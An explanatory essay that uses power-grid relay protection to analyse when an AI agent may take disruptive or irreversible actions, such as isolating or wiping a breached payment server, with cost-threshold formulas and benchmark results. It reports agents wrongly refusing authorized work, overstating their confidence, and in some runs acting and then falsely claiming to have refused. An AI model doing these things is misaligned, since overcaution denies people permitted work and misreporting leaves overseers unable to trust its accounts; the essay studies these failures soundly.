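# When an AI agent should take disruptive, irreversible actions without waiting for a human: lessons from power-grid protection

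## What is the agent deciding, and why compare it with a power grid?

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through software tools, for example by deleting a file or disabling an account, as well as answering in text. Companies use agents to write software, maintain servers and respond to security breaches. Some of these tools can do a great deal of damage if used at the wrong moment, so whoever sets up an agent must decide which actions it may take alone and which must wait for a person. Electrical engineers have faced a similar question for about a century. Automatic devices do much of the disruptive switching on a power grid, in fractions of a second, because a person would respond too late. Engineers have long experience of what happens when those devices act too easily and when they fail to act.

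In a hypothetical case, an AI agent watches an online retailer's servers at night. At 3:10 a.m., the agent finds that the server handling card payments has started sending large amounts of data to an address it has never contacted. Twenty minutes earlier, somebody created a new administrator account on the same machine. The logs are consistent with an intruder copying customers' card numbers, but also with a contractor having moved the nightly backup to a new provider and forgotten to tell anyone.

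The agent could isolate the server by cutting its network connections, which would stop the copying but also stop all sales until somebody reconnected the machine. It could wipe the server and reinstall it from a clean copy, which would remove an intruder's software along with the evidence of the break-in and any payment records that exist nowhere else. It could take a holding action, a limited, reversible step that contains harm while a person decides. In this case, that would mean blocking traffic to the one unfamiliar address while card payments continue. It could call the engineer on call, who is asleep and may take five minutes or an hour to answer. Or it could just keep watching.

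The agent can combine some of these actions, such as blocking the address and calling the engineer at the same time. Doing nothing belongs on the list because it has consequences too. If the break-in is real, the attacker steals more card numbers every minute, and nobody can undo the theft.

### How a grid disconnects a fault

A power grid is a network of high-voltage lines that connects power stations to the places that use electricity. *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry, describes two features that make grids hard to run. First, generators had to produce electricity at the instant customers used it, because storing it in bulk was too expensive, though batteries have since eased this constraint a little. Second, alternating current spreads across all the available paths, with more flowing where resistance is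 lower, and operators cannot steer it with a valve. When one line drops out, the power it carried moves at once onto the others.

A fault is an abnormal condition on the grid, usually a short circuit, such as when lightning strikes a line or a hot, sagging conductor comes too close to a tree. Current then flows through an unintended path. A relay measures current and voltage at one place and, when they cross a threshold set by an engineer, sends a command to a circuit breaker, a heavy switch that opens the circuit. This automatic disconnection is called a trip. Each relay protects a particular part of the grid, called its protective zone. According to the Task Force's glossary, the basic philosophy is to automatically take out of service any equipment that a lasting fault threatens to damage.

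A breaker must cut off a faulty line quickly because the fault can throw generators out of step. A turbine drives a generator's rotor, and the grid holds the rotor back by drawing power. Normally the two balance, and all the generators on the network turn in step. During a short circuit close to a power station, the generator can't deliver its full power to the grid, but the turbine keeps pushing as hard as before, so the rotor speeds up and runs ahead of the others. Once a breaker has cut off the faulty line, the grid can draw power again and slow the rotor down, if it has not already run too far ahead.

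Engineers can calculate how far the rotor can advance before the generator falls out of step. They plot the generator's power against the angle by which its rotor leads. The area between the turbine's power and the electrical output during the fault represents the energy the rotor gains, and the corresponding area after the fault represents the energy the grid can take back. If the second area cannot grow to equal the first, the generator falls out of step. The longest fault the system can survive is called the critical fault clearing time. ENTSO-E's *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017), a guide from the association of European grid operators, gives 150 milliseconds as an example of the standard that operators check this time against. The relay has to measure the fault, any signal has to travel between the two ends of the line,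 and the breaker has to open, all within the limit. Few people could press a button that quickly after seeing a light come on, let alone work out which line to cut.

Other problems develop slowly enough for people to handle. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags over minutes, so control-room operators have time to apply the main remedy, which is to change how much each power station produces. According to the Task Force, the rule at the time gave operators at most 30 minutes after losing a line or a generator to make the grid able to withstand the next loss. Both people and machines use some measures, such as load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

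Whether a machine or a person decides therefore depends mostly on the time available, not on how drastic the action is. Cutting a major transmission line is about as drastic as routine grid work gets, and a machine does it without human approval, while a person may decide on a modest change in a power station's output.

It also matters that a breaker can close again. After a trip, the equipment often recloses the line automatically, sometimes several times, to test whether the fault has gone. If the fault remains, the line goes into lockout, and the breaker generally stays open until someone resets it. The action a relay takes quickly and without supervision is therefore one that its designers made easy to reverse, even though the consequences of a trip may not be. Isolating the payment server resembles a trip in this respect. Wiping it has no counterpart in a relay's ordinary work, so the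 grid example doesn't directly support letting an agent do that at the same speed.

### Two ways to be wrong

A relay can fail in two ways. A false trip is drastic action that wasn't needed, such as disconnecting a healthy line. In a missed trip, the relay acts late or not at all when action is needed, so the short circuit continues, damages equipment and may pull generators out of step. Teafatiller's *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* explains that "misoperation", the official North American term for a protection failure, includes delay in operating as well as failure to operate.

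The agent can make the same two errors. It makes a false trip if it mistakes a contractor's backup for an attack and isolates the payment server, which loses the company a night's sales. A missed trip would be to keep watching while an intruder copies card numbers.

Engineers have a term for avoiding each error. Dependability is how reliably a device acts when it should. Relay security, which is unrelated to cybersecurity, is how reliably it refrains from acting when it should not. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) defines perfect dependability as always clearing a fault on the protected equipment, and perfect relay security as never operating wrongly when that equipment has no fault. *Fly Safe and Level* (Costello), a white paper from a relay manufacturer, states that no one can maximize both at once.

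When a conductor touches something that carries electricity badly, the short circuit is faint. Only a small current leaks to earth, and a relay set to respond to large currents will miss it. Engineers can catch these faults by lowering the threshold of the relay element that measures earth current. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) considers a threshold of 0.5 amperes, measured in the relay's own circuit, which carries a scaled-down copy of the line's current. On lines of 230,000 volts and above, an element with that setting can respond to faults 1,000 miles away or more, far beyond the line it protects. Slight imbalances between conductors, errors in the measuring equipment and the surge from routine switching can also trigger it. Many utilities still use such sensitive settings because they want to clear faint faults quickly anywhere on the line, and they accept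 the risk of extra trips.

Raising the threshold makes the relay trip on fewer harmless disturbances but miss more faint faults. Because the two resemble each other, no setting can avoid this tradeoff while the relay relies on the same measurement. Pond and his co-authors describe utilities going back and forth between settings as a result. After a missed fault, engineers make the relay more sensitive. When it trips a healthy line some years later, they are inclined to undo the change.

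In the same paper, Pond and colleagues are more hopeful than Costello, and hold that modern relays can deliver both qualities without compromising either. The two positions are closer than they sound, because most of the improvements they propose give the relay more evidence than a single current reading. For instance, the relay can require the voltage to have dropped as well, which rules out many disturbances that only resemble a fault. Or it can wait five to seven cycles of the alternating current, about a tenth of a second, before acting on its most sensitive measurement, which makes false trips rarer but slows its response to the faintest faults. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, while moving a threshold only trades one for the other. But the voltage check also needs a threshold, which somebody has to set low enough to exclude false alarms and high enough to admit real faults.

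Wiring has a similar effect. Engineers often connect two relays in parallel, so that either one can trip the breaker. They can also connect them in series, so that the breaker trips only if both operate. Suppose, using invented figures, that each relay misses one real fault in 100 and trips falsely on one harmless disturbance in 100, and that their mistakes are independent. In parallel, the pair misses one fault in 10,000 but trips falsely on about two disturbances in 100. In series, it misses about two faults in 100 but trips falsely on one disturbance in 10,000. A human who must confirm an agent's action is like a second relay in series. Requiring confirmation should make unwarranted actions rarer but missed ones more common, because a justified action now fails whenever the person wrongly refuses or answers too late.

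### Tool calls and approval gates

Such a person can step in after the agent requests an action and before software carries it out. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as AI "capable of autonomous actions", but the model itself produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, for example "disconnect" and the name of the payment server. Ordinary software around the model then reads the request and carries it out.

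A developer can put an approval gate between the request and its execution. The gate holds the proposed action until a person or another program allows it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software first checks a list of forbidden actions, which it always blocks, then allows anything on a list of low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a human. On the company's servers, a sensible gate might forbid deleting the backups and let the agent read logs freely. Isolating the payment server would probably need approval from the engineer on call, and the question is whether the agent should have to wait for that approval at 3:10 a.m.

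Huang and Zhou describe a dilemma over how often the gate should request approval. If requests come too often, people begin to click "approve" by reflex, but if they come too seldom, irreversible damage gets through. Much depends on how the developer sorts actions into the lists. Huang and Zhou propose rating each action separately on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it does if it is wrong.

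### Disruptive and irreversible are different things

An action is disruptive if it interrupts something that people rely on. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an AI agent's action as irreversible if nothing can make up for it afterwards, or if doing so would take too many resources. People often confuse these two scales, perhaps because the most frightening actions, such as wiping a server, rank high on both.

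Isolating the payment server is disruptive because no customer can pay, but the engineer can reconnect it in a few minutes. Deleting the only copy of last month's access logs is irreversible but disrupts nobody that night, and the company may not realize what it has lost until an investigator asks for the logs. A gate that checked only for disruption would stop the agent from isolating the server but let it delete the logs.

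An agent's permission to use a tool does not settle the question either. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, point out that permission to make a call does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. They also warn that an action someone can later undo may do serious harm in the meantime. Reversibility therefore reduces the harm from a false trip, sometimes by a great deal, but does not eliminate it. For example, reconnecting the server does not bring back the customers who bought elsewhere.

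Whether the agent should act alone on the payment server depends on three quantities. Confidence is the probability, given the evidence, that the trouble is real. It is easier to establish for a relay, which measures physical quantities that lightning does not falsify, than for the agent, because an intruder may well tamper with the logs it reads. Reversibility is how fully and easily somebody can undo the action if the agent is wrong. The harm from delay is what accumulates between when the agent could act and when a human responds. For a short circuit near a power station, that harm becomes intolerable within a fraction of a second. For the payment server, it depends on how fast the data is leaving and how long it takes to wake the engineer.

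All three change while the agent waits. After another ten minutes of logs, the agent may find that the unfamiliar address belongs to a backup company, in which case waiting will have saved a night's sales. Or it may find card numbers in the outgoing traffic, and the intruder will have had ten more minutes to copy them.

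## How sure should an agent be before it acts alone?

An engineer who sets a relay faces a simpler version of the agent's problem. An overcurrent relay, the simplest kind, trips when the current rises above a chosen threshold. GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Overcurrent Relays* explains that the relay must trip at the smallest current a short circuit would draw, but not at the largest current the line carries without a fault, even in an emergency. The smallest short-circuit current typically comes from a fault at the far end of the line when few generators are running. The engineer has to set the threshold between these two currents.

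Both numbers are estimates, so the engineer leaves a margin on each side. One manufacturer's manual, ManualsLib's *Two step definite and inverse time delayed phase overcurrent protection*, gives a range for the threshold, from 1.2 times the largest load, divided by 0.95, up to 0.7 times the smallest fault current. The 1.2 allows for errors in estimating the load. The 0.95 is needed because a relay that has begun to respond resets only when the current falls slightly below its threshold. If a line's largest load is 400 amperes and its smallest fault current is 2,000, the threshold can be anywhere from about 505 to 1,400 amperes.

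Other engineers want wider margins. *Distance Protection in Distribution Systems* (Sinclair, Finney and colleagues, 2011) describes a common practice of setting the relay at least 30% above the largest load and below one third of the smallest fault current, so that it also catches faults weakened by a poor conductor. On the same line, that leaves only settings between 520 and 667 amperes. For North American transmission lines, NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings* says that a relay should not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating. The 150% approximates the current a line can carry for 15 minutes, plus a safety margin, so an overloaded line can stay in service while operators reduce its load.

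Sometimes no setting satisfies both limits. Distant faults on a long line draw less current. If the weakest draws only 1,200 amperes, a third of that is 400, well below the 520 needed to stay safely above the load. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines cause the same problem because they feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters that limit their own current to avoid damage. *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid* (Slane and Mate, 2026) reports that conventional generators often supply five times their normal current or more during a fault, while inverters may supply twice or less. If inverters sized to the 400-ampere load were the line's only source, a fault might draw 800 amperes. The manual's range would then shrink to 505–560 amperes, and no setting would satisfy the stricter rule.

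An engineer can then reduce one margin or, as with the voltage check for faint faults, give the relay more evidence. Sinclair and colleagues recommend distance relays, which compare voltage with current. A heavy load and a distant fault may draw similar currents, but the fault lowers the voltage and changes the timing between voltage and current. Zhao, Bouffard and Joós (2026) judge traditional overcurrent protection inadequate on networks with many inverters, and they also use voltage in *Pre-Fault Voltage Discrimination and Time-Domain Protection*.

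### From two costs to a threshold

The agent watching the payment server has no clear gap between break-ins and normal activity in which to set its threshold. A break-in and an unannounced backup can leave nearly identical logs, so any rule that catches every break-in will also flag some backups. The agent has to estimate the probability of a break-in and, instead of relying on margins as the engineer does, set its threshold by weighing the harm of acting on a false alarm against the harm of missing a break-in.

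Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Let F be the cost of a false trip and M the cost of a missed trip, each measured as the extra loss compared with making the right choice. Assume for now that the agent must either act at once or never act, which leaves out the option of waiting for a person. If it acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. If it does not act, its expected loss is pM. Acting is the better choice when (1 − p)F is less than pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the agent should act when:

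p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that a completed theft of card numbers would cost the retailer $2 million, and that isolating the server cuts off payments and loses $200,000 in sales whether or not there is an intruder. Then F is $200,000. M is $1.8 million, which is the cost of the theft minus the sales that even a justified isolation loses. The threshold is 0.2 / 2.0, or 0.10. At a probability just above that, the agent should isolate the server even though it will be wrong about nine times in ten.

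Wiping the server is different because it could destroy the payment records. If a mistaken wipe costs $2 million and M stays at $1.8 million, the threshold is 2.0 / 3.8, or about 0.53. A fuller calculation would put the threshold higher, because the records are lost even if the intruder is real, and a justified wipe therefore saves less than $1.8 million. The same evidence can justify one action and not another, so an agent that uses a single confidence threshold for every action will be wrong about at least one of them.

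The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it doesn't change if the company has overestimated both by a factor of two. But if the server held data worth much less to a thief, and M were $180,000, the threshold for isolating it would also rise to about 0.53. The company can cause as bad a decision by misjudging its losses as the agent can by misreading the logs.

### Rare threats and false alarms

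Rare threats make p easy to overestimate. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 99% of real break-ins and 1% of harmless cases, and one case in 1,000 is a real break-in. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms in 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. So 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

An agent that took "99% accurate" to mean a 99% chance of a break-in would wipe the server. The chance of a break-in after an alarm is only 9%, slightly too low to justify even isolating the server. The 99% is how often the detector sounds the alarm during a real break-in.

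More evidence can raise p quickly. The calculation is easier to follow in odds, the ratio of real cases to harmless ones. Before the alarm, the odds are 1 to 999. The alarm is 99 times as common in break-ins as in harmless cases, so it multiplies the odds by 99, to roughly 1 to 10. If a new administrator account, like the one on the payment server, is ten times as common in break-ins as in harmless cases, finding one brings the odds to about even and p to 0.50. That is well past the threshold for isolating the server but short of the one for wiping it.

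This multiplication only works if the two clues are independent. A contractor who moves a backup may well create an account to do it, in which case the new account adds little evidence beyond the unusual traffic. Relays can more easily tell a real problem from a harmless event. Faults are rare too, but on a line fed by conventional generators, a fault draws several times as much current as the largest load, and hardly anything harmless does that for long.

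### Can the agent's stated confidence serve as p?

A developer could ask the agent for a probability. To be usable in the formula, the probability has to be calibrated, which means that when the agent gives a probability of 80%, the predicted event happens about 80% of the time. The agent's probabilities also need to be higher in the real cases than in the harmless ones. A forecaster who gives the same average figure every day may be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in telling one day from another.

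Most of the recent evidence is about whether agents can predict their own success at a task, which is related to judging whether a threat is real but not the same. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 difficult software repairs, then had another copy of each model inspect the finished repairs and estimate the chance that each one worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its repairs worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77% and 22% of its repairs worked, while the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 61% and 27%. An agent that overestimated the chance of a break-in as badly as Gemini overestimated its repairs would treat a 22% chance as 77%, and would wipe a server that it should only have isolated.

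The models were mostly overconfident. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful repairs put it below 30%. Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Asking a second model doesn't provide independent evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. When the three models estimated their chances before starting, they agreed on whether a repair would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were right.

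*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that stated confidence exceeded the observed success rate for all three methods it tested. It concludes that the scores are useful for ranking cases but cannot be read as probabilities until they are recalibrated. Recalibration means comparing past scores with what happened. If the agent was right in 25% of the cases where it stated 75% confidence, the software around it can treat the next score of 75% as 25%.

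Recalibration corrects an agent's average confidence but adds no information about which repairs will work. Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates and cut the average gap between stated and actual success from 42 percentage points to about 1. But the model's original estimates had ranked a successful repair above a failed one only about 58% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. After recalibration, such an agent will mostly report a figure near its average success rate, which is accurate overall but gives little help in deciding whether to go ahead with a particular repair.

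In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging the results over whole runs also hid some overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. An agent that has been investigating an alert for an hour may therefore deserve less trust than its average record suggests.

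Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model with 7 billion parameters state, at every step, its confidence that it would finish the task. The main training reward for each statement was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. In a simulated household, the average calibration gap fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did not get worse at its tasks.

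The trained agent improved mostly at telling, from the first step, which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. It would therefore be better at recognizing types of alert it usually can't handle than at noticing that it had misread tonight's logs. The method also needs many cases with known outcomes. A retailer may see thousands of harmless alerts in a year but hardly any confirmed break-ins, so the agent would have few real threats to train on.

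### Judging an action and carrying it out

An agent's choices show how cautious it is in practice, whatever probability it would state. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models 106 workplace scenarios, each stopped just before an agent commits to an action such as sending a payment notice or changing a live system. The model received the request, the proposed action and the evidence, and decided whether to proceed or hold, which included asking a question or requesting approval. The right answer was to proceed in 56 scenarios and to hold in 50. The test covered 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and took the majority verdict of five trials.

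The models wrongly held authorized work on 28.1% of opportunities and wrongly allowed unsafe work on 1.0%. In relay terms, they made many missed trips and very few false ones. A model with this balance of errors is well suited to actions for which F is much larger than M, such as wiping a server. It is poorly suited to isolating the payment server, where a missed trip does nine times as much harm as a false one.

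The models were 98.5% accurate on scenarios based on well-known public failures. Serdar and Mertayak then wrote 13 "mirrors", which look like a famous incident but reverse the evidence. In one original, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people, using an income-averaging method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 model conditions held the notices. The mirror is a single notice for a confirmed overpayment, with signed checks of the legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process. Twenty-four of the 30 wrongly held that notice too. Accuracy across the mirrors was 63.8%, which suggests the models were reacting to the resemblance rather than the evidence.

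The strength of these findings depends on who decides the right answers. Serdar and Mertayak scored the models against their own labels, and had three people label the scenarios separately. The majority of the three agreed with the official label in 87.7% of cases. When the models were scored against the three people's labels, wrongly held work rose to 41.1% and wrongly allowed work fell to 0.36%, but the gap between the famous incidents and the mirrors shrank from about 35 percentage points to about 4. In another check, they removed 17 scenarios in which the test software had added a risk warning by matching keywords, and the error rates became 19.4% for wrongly held work and 1.25% for wrongly allowed work. The models still leaned towards holding work in both checks. The finding about mirrors is much weaker, because reasonable people seem to disagree about whether some of those actions should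 go ahead.

The models in SteerBench-Work only judge a written description without carrying anything out, and the proceed scenarios may have been harder than the hold ones. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents use tools in 42 simulated working environments and found the opposite tendency. They built 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is sound, and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets half of the tasks right but none of the pairs.

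Across 17 models, agents were correct on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of the act/abstain pairs. Agents often failed to abstain even when they had the relevant information. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of these failures happened after a tool had returned the warning sign.

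In 2.6% of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent took the action and then claimed to have refused, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention. On tasks that involved changing something, GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of such runs. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The traveller would have been left with no flight. An owner who reads only the agent's final message would believe that nothing had happened, so owners should check the record of tool calls instead.

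According to the formula, an agent should require stronger evidence when a wrong action would do more harm. In AgentAbstain, the possibility of lasting damage made almost no difference to how often agents held back. They refused 63.0% of the time when the task involved changing something and 62.0% when it only involved producing information.

Both tests included Gemini 3.1 Pro. As a judge in SteerBench-Work, it wrongly held between 36% and 41% of the authorized actions, depending on its reasoning setting, and allowed none of the unsafe ones. As a worker in AgentAbstain, it completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done but abstained from only 65.4% of those it should have refused. The tests differ in many ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the model seems to have been too cautious when asked whether an action was safe and not cautious enough when it had a task to complete.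 A developer who measures an agent's caution with a questionnaire may learn very little about how it behaves when using tools.

### Can training set the threshold?

Agents' lean towards acting may come partly from how developers score them. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a "compliance bias" in common tests, which count completed tasks and give no credit for a justified pause. They cite graders for web-browsing agents that give zero both to an agent that holds back and to one that leaks a user's credit card. In the formula, such a test sets F to zero, so the threshold is also zero and the best strategy is always to act.

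If scoring can cause the problem, different scoring might correct it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each. Agents could ask for these facts through a tool that simulated a knowledgeable colleague, but they first had to notice that something was missing, usually partway through the work. The agents solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask.

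Trinh and colleagues scored the agents' questions as well as their results. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. The combined score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. An agent that finds four gaps out of five by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex rarely asked questions and went ahead on false assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 detected its difficulty more often but did not always act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

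They then trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Each question about a real gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. The model also received a reward at the end of each task based on the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks held back for testing. A model trained only on database tasks also improved at programming, and one trained only on programming improved at database tasks. This suggests that the training taught something more general than a list of things to ask about.

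These rewards imply a threshold of the same form as F/(F + M). Let q be the chance that a question concerns a real gap. Ignoring the reward at the end, asking increases the expected reward when 0.3q is greater than 0.1(1 − q), or when q is above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. A developer who wanted fewer questions could raise the threshold to 0.50 by raising the penalty to 0.3. In principle, penalties proportional to F and M could teach an agent when to isolate a server in the same way, though HiL-Bench did not test anything like this.

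Training an agent to make the decision directly builds into the model how much harm each mistake would do, but that harm changes. The payment server is worth more on the busiest shopping day of the year than on a quiet Tuesday, and a new backup of the payment records would make a mistaken wipe much less harmful. Grid engineers face a similar problem. GE Vernova notes that overcurrent relays are the quickest to need readjustment as the system around them changes. If the agent instead reports a well-calibrated probability, ordinary software can compare it with one threshold for isolating and another for wiping, and the company can change either threshold without retraining the agent.

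Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested an external control of this kind, a checkpoint that blocks an agent's next action when information, verification or authority is missing. Across 144 scenarios and seven families of models, it stopped 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and allowed 75–92% of authorized ones. They report that developers can adjust the balance between the two. When the checkpoint blocks an action, it may direct the agent to ask a person. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench replied at once, and a wasted question lowered the score by a tenth of a point. The engineer on call may take an hour to reply, and the card numbers would continue to leak during that time.

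## What does waiting for a human cost?

An hour's delay matters far more if the payment server is leaking data quickly than if it is leaking slowly. Grid engineers build this distinction into many overcurrent relays. When the current passes the relay's threshold, the relay waits before tripping in case the current is only a brief surge, such as the one a large motor draws when it starts. The larger the current, the shorter the wait. Engineers call this inverse-time protection.

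The international standard for these relays, IEC (2009), fixes the constants for several curves. The formula for the "standard inverse" curve is:

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the time to trip in seconds, I is the measured current, and Is is the current setting above which the relay starts timing. The engineer chooses TMS, the time multiplier setting, to scale every wait. The constants 0.14 and 0.02 determine the curve's shape.

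Suppose an engineer sets the relay on the 400-ampere line at 600 amperes, with a TMS of 0.1. A current of 1,200 amperes is twice the setting, and 2^0.02 is about 1.014, so the relay trips after 0.1 × 0.14 / 0.014, or about 1.0 second. At 6,000 amperes, ten times the setting, it trips after 0.3 seconds. At 660 amperes, only 10% above the setting, it takes more than seven seconds to trip.

Engineers choose a steeper curve where damage builds up faster. Schneider Electric's *Appendix D IEC255 Inverse Time Tables* includes an "extremely inverse" curve. At the same TMS, a relay using this curve waits 2.7 seconds when the current is twice the setting and 0.08 seconds when it is ten times the setting. Doubling a large current cuts the wait to about a quarter. The rate of heating in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the relay allows roughly the same total heating whatever the current.

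A relay can instead use a fixed delay, an option that manufacturers such as Protecta offer. An approval gate would work the same way if it waited ten minutes for an answer and then let the agent act. A fast leak could then run for as long as a slow one before the agent acted.

A real fault current often changes during the wait. The American standard, IEEE (1996), handles this with an integral equation that in effect keeps a running total of the fraction of the allowed time the relay has used. If the current on the example line stays at twice the setting for half a second, it uses up half of the one second allowed at that level. If it then jumps to ten times the setting, where the full wait is 0.3 seconds, the relay trips after half that time, 0.15 seconds later.

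An agent could follow the same principle and wait less as the danger grows. But a relay waits only in case the current falls, while the agent waits for a person who probably knows things it doesn't. The agent has to weigh that person's better judgement against the harm done before they answer.

### Adding the wait to the calculation

The threshold F/(F + M) came from a choice between acting at once and never acting. Now suppose the agent can either act alone or ask a person, who takes time to answer but always decides correctly. F is still the cost of a false trip and p the probability that the threat is real. Let c be the cost of asking, such as the person's time, and D the harm a real threat does during the wait.

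If the agent acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. If it asks, it pays c in every case and D only when the threat is real, so its expected loss is c + pD. Acting alone is better when:

(1 − p)F < c + pD

Adding pF to both sides and subtracting c gives F − c < p(F + D). Dividing by F + D gives the threshold:

p > (F − c) / (F + D)

Suppose asking a human is free and a real intruder steals $10,000 worth of card numbers a minute. Isolating the server by mistake still costs $200,000, and wiping it by mistake still costs $2 million.

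| Wait for an answer | Harm during the wait (D) | Threshold for isolating | Threshold for wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $20,000 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 60 minutes | $600,000 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 180 minutes | $1.8 million | 0.10 | 0.53 |

If the engineer will answer within two minutes, the agent should isolate the server without waiting only when it is almost certain of a break-in. If the answer will take an hour, a one-in-four chance of a break-in is enough to justify acting alone. If it will take three hours, the agent should use the same thresholds as if it could never ask, because the answer would come too late to save any money. By then the intruder would have taken $1.8 million of the $2 million worth of data, and isolating the server would cost as much in lost sales as the remaining data is worth.

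The same inequality gives the agent an inverse-time curve. If asking is free and a real threat costs L dollars a minute, the longest wait worth accepting is F(1 − p) / (pL) minutes. If the probability of a break-in is 0.50 given the evidence, the limit for isolating the server is 20 minutes. If the data leaves twice as fast, the limit falls to 10 minutes. If the probability rises to 0.90 at the original rate, the limit is just over two minutes.

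The agent will rarely know how long the engineer will take to answer. Suppose the engineer is equally likely to answer in 5 minutes or in 60, and the chance of a break-in is 0.50. Isolating the server at once has an expected loss of $100,000. Waiting for the engineer, however long that takes, has an expected loss of $162,500, because the average wait is 32.5 minutes. The agent can also call, wait five minutes, and isolate the server if nobody has answered, which has an expected loss of $75,000. Half the time, the agent gets the engineer's judgement after five minutes, and the other half, it avoids waiting another 55 minutes.

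The cost of asking barely changes these thresholds. If waking the engineer costs $500, the two-minute threshold for isolating the server stays at 0.91. The cost matters more when deciding whether to call at all. Asking is better than ignoring the alert when p is greater than c / (M − D), which is about 1 in 3,600 for a two-minute wait, so an alert with a 9% chance of being real easily justifies a phone call.

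Some models of approval leave out the harm done during the wait. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate what share of an agent's actions a company should leave unreviewed. They compare the cost of a review with the expected harm from an unreviewed action, which grows as errors feed into later actions. Under their model, a company should review everything if the harm exceeds the cost of review. At a probability of 0.50, isolating the server without approval has an expected cost of $100,000 and a review costs perhaps $500, so the agent would always have to ask, even though an hour's wait would cost $300,000 on average. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the quantities in their equation, and a company would have just as much trouble finding good figures for D.

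The formula with D assumes that the person always decides correctly. Accounting for the expected loss from the person's mistakes has the same effect as raising c, so it lowers the threshold for acting alone. The formula also treats p as fixed during the wait, although the agent can keep reading the logs and update p.

### Using the wait to gather evidence

*Sequential Decisions* states as a basic theorem of expected utility theory that it is strictly better to postpone a decision to see evidence that might change it, if getting that evidence has no downside. So the agent is justified in acting before it has seen all the evidence only if waiting has some downside, and it has to decide how much evidence is worth waiting for.

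Statisticians took up this problem during the Second World War. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing a fixed number of pairs, such as 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was obviously better. Two government statisticians, Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, could not solve the problem and took it to their colleague Abraham Wald.

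The solution in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) is to keep making observations until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two explanations. After each observation, the investigator calculates how many times as likely all the evidence so far would be under the first explanation as under the second. If this ratio rises above an upper boundary, the investigator accepts the first explanation, and if it falls below a lower boundary, the second. Otherwise, the investigator makes another observation. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

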